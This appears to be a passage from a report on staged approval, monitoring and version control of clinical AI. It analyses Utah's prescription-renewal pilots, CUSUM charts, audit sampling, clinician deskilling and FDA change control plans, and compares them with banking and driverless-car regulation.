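The board's case also has a gap. The board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal, but Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact. If so, the AI's questions could be more thorough than current practice. The pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals, so its results cannot show which side is right.

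### What Legion's pass marks can detect

Legion Health's agreement fills the most obvious gap in Doctronic's. Its AI renews a narrower set of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients on maintenance treatment. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions before it can move to the next stage. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. Once the AI passes that stage, they review a random sample each month.

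More than 98% of 250 means at most 4 disagreements, since 5 would be exactly 98%. By the same reasoning, the second gate allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000. If *p* is the true rate of disagreement and cases are independent, the chance of passing a gate with *n* cases and at most *c* disagreements is:

P(pass) = Σ<sub>k=0…c</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

| True rate of disagreement | Passes first gate | Passes second gate | Passes both |
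|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The first gate is weaker than the second, but passing it removes the more important protection, which is review before decisions take effect. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2%, which is too high to meet the standard, has a 44% chance of passing the first gate. The second gate would almost certainly stop it, but by then physicians would have found about 20 questionable decisions among the 1,000, all after they had taken effect. The state could limit this by halting the phase at the tenth disagreement, when failure is already certain. At a rate of 2%, that would come after about 500 cases.

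Good systems can also fail the second gate. A system that physicians disagree with exactly 1% of the time would fail more often than not, although few people would call that rate of disagreement unsafe.

These thresholds look very strict compared with Doctronic's results. At a 91% rate of agreement, 250 renewals would produce about 22 disagreements, more than five times Legion's limit. Even the more generous 97% rate would fall short. Physicians might not meet the standard either. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree about 91% of the time, a physician in the AI's place would almost never pass Legion's first gate.

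Legion's cases may be easier, because its rules exclude many complicated patients. But a score above 98% could also mean that reviewers were deferring to the AI. The way to find out is to measure how often physicians agree with each other on the same cases. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should now give how often reviewers disagreed with the AI beside a measured rate of how often humans disagreed with each other. They should also give the date of each move to a new phase and the results that justified it.

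### What the gates do not measure

None of these gates measures what happened to the patients. They check whether the AI and the physician reach the same decision, so they miss any error that both make. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but passing a gate does not require following patients up. Its agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes in phase three, but the agreement lasts only 12 months, so the review is of limited use.

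The early phases can also end too soon to observe most outcomes. A patient who receives a 90-day renewal takes the tablets for three months, but the case counts towards the 250 as soon as a physician has reviewed it. If requests came in quickly, the AI could complete both early phases before the first patients had finished their supply.

Reviewers would probably miss rare harm in 250 cases even if they knew every outcome immediately. If one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, the chance of seeing none is 0.999<sup>250</sup>, or 78%. Over all 1,250 cases in the first two phases, it is still 29%. Sampling in phase three makes detection slower. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is seriously wrong, a 10% sample would include such a case about once in ten months, and a 5% sample about once in 20.

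Reviewers may also lack information. In Doctronic's results, physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the physician can agree on a renewal that both would have refused had they known. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot, and weighs the benefits of access against the limited information on which clinicians routinely renew prescriptions. The state's slides list improved requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

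A gate based on outcomes would use pharmacy and hospital records to follow patients for at least the length of the renewal and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs in the same months. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, with a margin of half a percentage point, the earlier calculation gave 8,300 patients in each group, compared with 1,250 in the pilots' first two phases. The state could still use the small gates to find common faults, and treat phase three as the start of a larger study instead of the end of testing.

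Critics outside Utah have called for independent evaluation of the state's Doctronic pilot and public reporting of its performance. In a JAMA Health Forum analysis described in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, they credited the state with meaningful safeguards but found little evidence from before deployment.

### The expansion in October 2026

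Utah has continued to add pilots while Doctronic's results are incomplete. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three new ones on 8 October. In the two that had not yet begun, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. The third, Nolla Health, launched in September with permission to issue first prescriptions for acne, a wider power than renewing a drug that a clinician has already chosen.

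But the possible harm is smaller. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. The office's rules exclude children, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients with severe acne. A bad treatment choice will usually cause irritation or delay, and the patient can stop using it, so mild acne is a sensible place to start.

The published descriptions of Nolla's stages again differ. The right-hand column gives the office's general description of pilots that diagnose and treat, and the office counts Nolla among them.

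| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology on Nolla | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | One physician, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians |
| Review after issue | Daily, for 500 patients | Weekly |
| Sampling | Weekly | Monthly, at least 10% of cases |
| Mark for leaving the first stage | None given | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop", across hundreds of cases |

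Requiring 95% agreement over 100 patients would be a loose test. An AI whose true rate of disagreement with physicians was 8% would still pass 18% of the time. Using "hundreds of cases" would make the test stricter, but a first stage of 100 patients can provide that many only if each patient is counted several times. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, which would be enough to pass this test but not Legion's.

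The hard-stop condition is valuable because it covers errors that should never happen, such as prescribing to a pregnant patient. But its strength as a test depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If only ten of the first 100 should have been, and the AI stopped all ten, the true rate of missed stops could still be as high as 26%. The company could test this condition more thoroughly, without risk to anyone, by using several hundred invented patients.

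The newer rules also specify when an AI loses its autonomy. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then return to reviewing every case. Under Doctronic's original agreement, either side can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but no specific event triggers a return to full review.

It is still legally unclear whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones.

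### Two older ladders

Banks and driverless-car companies have worked under staged approval for much longer. The rules they follow differ from Utah's mainly in the evidence required before each step.

Under the Basel Committee's international standards, a bank can ask its supervisor for permission to calculate part of its required capital from its own ratings of borrowers. Better ratings can mean less capital, so the bank has an incentive to rate borrowers optimistically. Before approval, the bank must have spent at least three years using a rating system broadly in line with the standards. The ratings must have played an essential part in approving loans and managing risk, and a system built only to win approval does not qualify. Estimates of how often borrowers default must draw on at least five years of data from at least one source.

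The three years give outcomes time to mature. These ratings predict default within one year, so every loan rated in the first two years has a complete result by the time the supervisor decides. Meanwhile, the bank uses the ratings in lending decisions but cannot yet use them to reduce its capital requirement. Even after approval, the final Basel III rules prevent a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. A bank that stops meeting the conditions must present a plan to meet them again, and the supervisor can demand more capital or reconsider the approval.

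California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. In April 2025, the DMV proposed revised rules that would require at least 50,000 miles of driving for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks at each testing step. The rules would also require a safety case.

The 50,000-mile distance for cars is long enough to reveal frequent faults but too short to reveal much about injuries. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, that distance would produce 0.04 injuries on average. A car ten times as dangerous would have a 68% chance of causing none. Nearly all the assurance about serious crashes therefore has to come from the safety case and from what happens after each permit is granted.

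California's strength is that it can withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension moved it back to an earlier stage. The 2025 revision adds less severe restrictions, such as limits on fleet size or where a fleet may drive.

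| | Utah's renewal pilots | Basel ratings | California permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the next step | Physicians' agreement on 250 cases, then 1,000 | Three years of use and five years of default data | Safety case and 50,000 test miles for cars |
| Are outcomes known by then? | Mostly not | Yes, for loans rated in the first two years | Yes, but serious crashes are too rare to count |
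| Ways to withdraw | End the pilot; newer pilots also return to full review | Extra capital, or loss of approval | Immediate suspension, or a smaller fleet |

Of the three, only the Basel rule makes an organisation wait for delayed outcomes. Utah could adopt a similar rule by requiring a fixed share of patients to complete their renewal period before a group of medicines advances. This would delay each advance by up to three months, which is short compared with the time Doctronic has already spent in phase one.

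### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, expanded its home-buying programme faster than the results came in. From 2018, through Zillow Offers, it bought homes, made light repairs and resold them, usually some months later. Zillow could tell whether it had paid too much for a home only when it resold it.

Zillow bought 3,805 homes and sold 2,086 in the second quarter of 2021, then bought 9,680 and sold 3,032 in the third. By the end of September it owned 9,790 homes and had contracts to buy about 8,200 more. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying programme and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose at least another $240 million in the following quarter.

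The record only partly supports the many accounts that blame an algorithm for Zillow's home-buying losses. Zillow used models to forecast resale prices, and from February 2021 it used its automated estimate as the opening cash offer for some homes. But people decided how quickly to expand and how aggressively to price, and Zillow also blamed an unusually volatile market and its limited capacity to renovate homes. The public figures do not separate the effect of the models' errors from the effect of those decisions.

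Zillow's write-down came to about $31,000 for each home it owned at the end of September. If an exposure cap had kept the company from growing beyond the 3,142 homes it had owned three months earlier, the write-down would have been about $98 million at the same average loss.

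## Monitoring, stepping back and changing the model

The clinic's permission to let the AI discharge 800 patients a month is based on evidence about past patients, past working habits and one version of the software, and all three change. A new disease or referral form alters the cases that arrive. Family doctors learn which wording gets an appointment, specialists come to trust the AI more or less than before, and the developer replaces the model.

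Drift is change over time in the cases or in how they relate to outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used hospital records to monitor a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic when the calculator was left unchanged. A version that the researchers kept retraining stayed accurate.

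### Four layers of monitoring

| Layer | Example at the clinic | Time to a signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Referrals become shorter, or more patients are over 80 | Days | Any change in risk among patients who look the same |
| Decision rates | The AI discharges 75% of referrals instead of 67% | Weeks | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
| Audit sample | Specialists examine a random 10% of discharges | Weeks | Rare faults, and diseases that specialists also miss |
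| Matured outcomes | Late diagnoses within 12 months | More than a year | Very little, but the harm has already happened |

Input monitoring is good at finding technical faults. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, uses a model to decide which chronic patients its nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring found a shift in one blood test in mid-2023, a few months after a change of test kit. The shift came from the measurements rather than from any change in the patients. It could have distorted the model's risk scores if the test had been a more influential input.

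Input monitoring is much worse at showing whether decisions have become less safe. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal. These monitors compared 22 inputs at every step, so some alerts appeared by chance before anything had changed. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the relation between such signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable". They found 39 sources describing ways to monitor clinical AI, but only nine reported any test or use of the method in a clinic.

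Free text is harder to monitor because the clinic has to choose what to measure. A narrow measure, such as how often referrals mention weight loss, detects that change quickly but misses others, while a broad one covers more kinds of change but reacts slowly to each. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that continually update their estimate of what has changed, using an anytime-valid method to limit false alarms. On three sets of real text and images, including data from software that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate.

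### The cumulative-sum chart

Once outcomes mature, the clinic could simply step back after any month with 14 or more late diagnoses, when it expects eight. But three months in a row with 12 are stronger evidence of trouble than one month with 14, and this rule would ignore them. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses. After the *n*th patient completes 12 months of follow-up, its value is:

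*S*<sub>n</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>n−1</sub> + *Y*<sub>n</sub> − *r*)

Here *Y*<sub>n</sub> is 1 if the patient had a late diagnosis and 0 if not. The reference rate *r* lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so the clinic could use 1.25%. Each late diagnosis raises the chart by almost 1, and about 80 safe discharges cancel that rise. Because the chart never falls below zero, a long good record cannot offset a later deterioration.

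For simplicity, the table shows the chart updated once a month. Each month's 800 patients lower the chart's value by 10, and each late diagnosis raises it by 1. The clinic has set the alarm at 10.

| Month | Late diagnoses | Change | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | +3 | 10 (alarm) |

None of the last three months would be very unusual by itself for an AI with a true rate of 1%, but together they trigger the alarm.

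A lower threshold finds trouble sooner but gives more false alarms. The next table shows approximate averages for a chart updated after every patient.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms at a true rate of 1% | Outcomes needed to detect 1.5% | Outcomes needed to detect 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | 1.5 months' worth | 0.7 months' worth |
| 10 | 8 years | 4 months' worth | 1.6 months' worth |
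| 15 | 70 years | 6 months' worth | 2.4 months' worth |

The outcome delay adds to these times. If the AI's rate doubles to 2% today, the first affected patients will complete their follow-up in 12 months, and with a threshold of 10 the alarm will sound after about 13.6 months. By then the AI will have caused about 109 extra late diagnoses. Lowering the threshold to 5 would prevent only about seven of them and cause a false alarm every eight months. If outcomes were immediate, the same change would halve the harm. A long delay therefore favours a fairly high threshold, because a lower one adds false alarms and saves little time.

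Counting earlier events helps more. A second chart could follow only diagnoses made in the first three months after discharge, for which the clinic expects a rate of 0.4%. With a reference rate of 0.5% and a threshold of 10, this chart would detect a doubling about seven months after it began, with a false alarm roughly every 19 years. That would halve the number of extra late diagnoses if the new errors showed up early. The clinic would still need the 12-month chart for slow-growing cancers.

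False alarms also become more frequent with more charts. Ten charts for ten groups of patients, each with a false alarm every eight years, would together produce one about every nine months.

### Bristol and Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM chart to old medical records, adjusting for how risky each case was. One set covered heart operations on babies under one year old from 1984 to 1995 at Bristol Royal Infirmary, the site of a British medical scandal. The test could have raised an alarm there after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, about four years before the end of the records. The test found no significant deviation among a team of heart surgeons in London.

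Harold Shipman was a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. Depending on the data source and the comparator, the test could have flagged him in 1985 or not until 1997. That twelve-year difference came from choices unrelated to the formula, so the clinic should choose its data source and comparator before it debates thresholds.

Even an alarm at the earlier date would have come too late for many victims. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a woman Shipman killed in January 1986, just after the possible alarm, as the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims. They add that the alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on death rates for individual family doctors.

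A later pilot study charted 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 320 alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening and investigating alarms carefully. For the clinic, an alarm may likewise mean that sicker patients have started to arrive. But the clinic can suspend its AI during the investigation without the injustice that suspending a doctor could cause.

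### Audit samples

An audit sample gives evidence within weeks, but it has to be large to find a rare fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of discharges and reviewers recognise a share *h* of the affected cases, the rule of three gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*n* = 3 / (*p* × *h*)

The table assumes that reviewers recognise 80%.

| The fault affects | Audits needed | Time at 80 audits a month | Time if specialists review all 800 |
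|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discharge in 50 | 190 | 2 months | 1 week |
| 1 in 200 | 750 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,750 | 4 years | 5 months |

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge on audited cases. The clinic could chart reviewers' objections the same way, but this would catch only large faults. With the panel error rates used earlier, 80 audits a month would produce 4.6 objections at a true rate of 1% and 5.2 at 2%, too small a difference to notice.

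The sample must be random because the AI may be confident when it is wrong. Suppose specialists audit only the 80 discharges about which the AI is least sure, and these include four of the month's eight harmful ones. The audit will look productive because it covers those four, but it will never cover the other four, about which the AI was more confident. The clinic may still audit uncertain cases more heavily, as long as every discharge has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the results accordingly.

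Reviewers should decide before they see the AI's answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. If the same happened at the clinic, seeing the AI's decision would make reviewers less likely to object to wrong discharges. The clinic should also mix in referrals for which the AI recommended an appointment, because if every audited case is a discharge, reviewers will know what the AI decided even when its output is hidden.

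### When the AI prevents what it predicts

Monitoring becomes harder when the AI's output changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital's model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis if untreated. Doctors treat 80 of them, which halves their risk, and leave 20 untreated. About 16 treated and 8 untreated patients develop sepsis. That is 24 cases rather than the 40 expected from the model's estimates, so the model appears to overestimate risk even though its estimates were correct.

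Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, including researchers at the FDA, studied a simple remedy, monitoring only untreated patients. In the example, this gives 8 of 20, or exactly 40%. It would not measure overall accuracy fairly, because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. It can work for calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk among patients with the same prediction. For that, either doctors' treatment decisions must depend only on information in the records, or any bias from unrecorded information must stay constant over time.

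The remedy works less well as doctors come to trust the model. If they treated 98 of the 100 patients, the two left untreated would have less than one case of sepsis a month between them. In simulations, heavy reliance on the model greatly delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients. Heavy reliance made little difference when the change also affected low-risk patients, since many of them remained untreated.

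Retraining can delay alarms too. After a large simulated change, it postponed the median alarm by 80 patients, although it had not yet repaired the model. After a small change, the model often recovered before the chart could signal, so no alarm was needed. Monitoring and retraining need separate data, because the usual calculation of false alarms no longer holds if the outcomes used for monitoring also update the model.

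A hospital could instead randomise treatment among suitable patients. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital. Randomising helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors would otherwise rarely have chosen. A seventh, naive procedure, which ignored the model's influence, detected the change fastest in some simulations, partly because follow-up appointments had already made the predictions look bad, but was among the slowest in others. The most powerful approach checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients.

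The clinic's main count mostly avoids this problem because a discharge triggers no treatment that could prevent a late diagnosis. The exception is a recall after an audit, which already counts as a late diagnosis if it reveals a serious disease.

### Stepping back

Before extending the AI system's autonomy, the clinic should write down what will trigger a response and what each response will be. An organisation that waits for an alarm before deciding how to respond will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

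| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The AI discharges a patient despite a listed warning symptom | Specialists approve every discharge until the clinic has found the cause |
| The software or data feed changes without notice | The same, from that day |
| Either CUSUM chart reaches its threshold | The same, while the committee investigates |
| The share of referrals discharged leaves its usual range for two weeks | Specialists review every discharge within a week |
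| Too few specialists are available to take over | The AI's intake falls to what they could handle |

After any of the first three, the AI should regain its autonomy only by passing a new gate. Going back to the previous version of the software may not help, because that version may also fail if the patients have changed.

Stepping back protects future patients but not the 9,600 whose outcomes are still pending. If the AI's rate had been 2% for the whole year, about 72 of them would have an undiagnosed serious disease (using the timing of diagnoses given earlier). Rereading every referral at 20 minutes each would take 3,200 hours, roughly two years' work for one specialist. The clinic should start with the 2,400 patients discharged in the last three months, because they would include about 38 of the 72 and their diseases have had the least time to progress. If the investigation identifies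 a particular fault, such as missed weight loss, searching for the affected referrals would be even faster.

The clinic also needs enough specialist time to carry out its fallback plan. Under sampled review, specialists spend about 27 hours a month reading the AI's discharges. Approving all 800 would take 267 hours, so the clinic needs about 240 more hours a month, available at short notice. It won't have them if it has cut posts because the AI saved time. A practice week every few months, in which specialists make every decision, would show whether they can cope.

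### Whether people can still take over

People who rely on an AI may get worse at working without it. A study at four Polish centres examined colonoscopies from before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

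| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Adenomas found in |
|---|---|---|
| Before regular AI use | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After regular AI use began | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The study ended only about three months after the AI was introduced. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and a decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The result is worrying but not conclusive, because the study compared two periods and something else that changed over the winter, such as workload or the choice of patients examined without AI, could explain part of the decline.

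Reading referrals is a different skill, but a similar loss would double the clinic's rate of late diagnosis. In the earlier example, its specialists catch 100 of 120 serious diseases a month and miss 20. If they caught a fifth fewer, as the Polish doctors did, they would miss 40, and the rate would rise from 1% to 2%. If the AI's rate had also doubled, having the specialists take over would bring no improvement.

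The best protection is for specialists to keep deciding a random share of all eligible referrals without the AI. This keeps them in practice, gives the clinic an up-to-date comparison for the AI and reveals any decline in the specialists' skill. But if the specialists get worse, the AI could look acceptable by comparison, so the clinic should also keep the absolute limit of 1.5%.

### New versions

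Anthropic, an American AI company, launched its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If a clinic had built its system on Fable 5 and immediately started discharging patients, it would have its first complete month of outcomes in July 2027, when Fable 5.2 would be eight months old.

A new version is also easy to overlook. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that a supplier's update to the underlying model creates a new version even if the product keeps its name. For systems that learn from their own experience, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retained self-update as a new version that needs requalifying.

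There are four ways to deal with a new version:

| Approach | Time needed | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old version | None | The supplier will keep it available | Known faults remain, and patients still change |
| Rerun old cases | Days | The model has not learned the outcomes | Old cases may not resemble new ones |
| Bridging study | Months | Evidence on the old version still holds | Both versions must run together |
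| Discount old evidence | None at first | The versions are similar enough to combine | Old results can hide a bad update |

Freezing the model is the only approach that ensures the evidence from a test applies to the system in use, so the clinic should insist on a contract that requires it for the duration of the test. Rerunning old cases is an easy way to reject a bad update, but each revision needs a fresh batch of them, as in the original back-test.

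A bridging study links a new version to the evidence on the old one by comparing the two on the same live cases. Suppose each version would discharge 800 patients a month, and 776 are the same people. For three months, the old version keeps making the decisions, and specialists see the 72 patients whom only the new one would have discharged. They find serious disease in two of them. Two cases in 2,400 discharges give an upper bound of 0.26%, so the new version's rate should exceed the old one's by no more than 0.26 percentage points. If complete outcomes had put the old version below 1.2%, the new one would be below about 1.46%, just inside the limit. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence in their sum could be as low as 90%. The study takes three months, compared with about 20 for a new randomised test, but it works only if the versions mostly agree. If they differed on 200 discharges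 a month instead of 24, the specialists would probably find too many cases of disease for this simple bound to be useful.

Discounting counts each old case as a fraction *w* of a new one:

rate = (*w* × *d*<sub>old</sub> + *d*<sub>new</sub>) / (*w* × *n*<sub>old</sub> + *n*<sub>new</sub>)

Here *d* is the number of late diagnoses and *n* the number of patients. Suppose the old version had 53 late diagnoses among 5,300 patients and the new one has had 16 among 800, or 2%. If *w* is one half, the combined rate is 1.2%, well within the limit. If *w* is one tenth, it is 1.6%. Because the choice of *w* can determine whether the combined rate is within the limit, the committee has to fix it before seeing the new results. It should also look at the new version's results alone.

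The sensible order for the clinic is to freeze the version until it has passed its gate, then test proposed updates on old cases and reject those that do poorly, then run a bridging study on any updates that remain. The clinic should restart the CUSUM charts at zero for the new version and keep separate charts for the old version's cases that are still awaiting outcomes.

### Change control plans and their limits

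US law lets medical device makers agree some updates with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker can then introduce the changes the plan covers without applying again. Other significant changes can still require a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists this boundary among the subjects of the guidance.

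Such a plan is valuable because it sets the test before anyone knows how the new version performs. But if outcomes take a year, the maker will either wait a year before each update or validate it on old cases and experts' opinions. The guidance calls for test data that developers have not seen and for a justified reference standard. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that grade other systems' output, so a plan could rely on a poor automated judge.

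The maker may also not control changes to the model, because many products depend on a language model that another company can update on its own schedule. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, invited comments until 19 October but sets no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks how device makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Device makers have little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

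The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That could be reasonable for software whose mistakes are found within days, but it would be a poor trade for the clinic, where even the faster chart would take about seven months to detect a doubling of harm. With outcomes that late, the regulator would also need to cap exposure.
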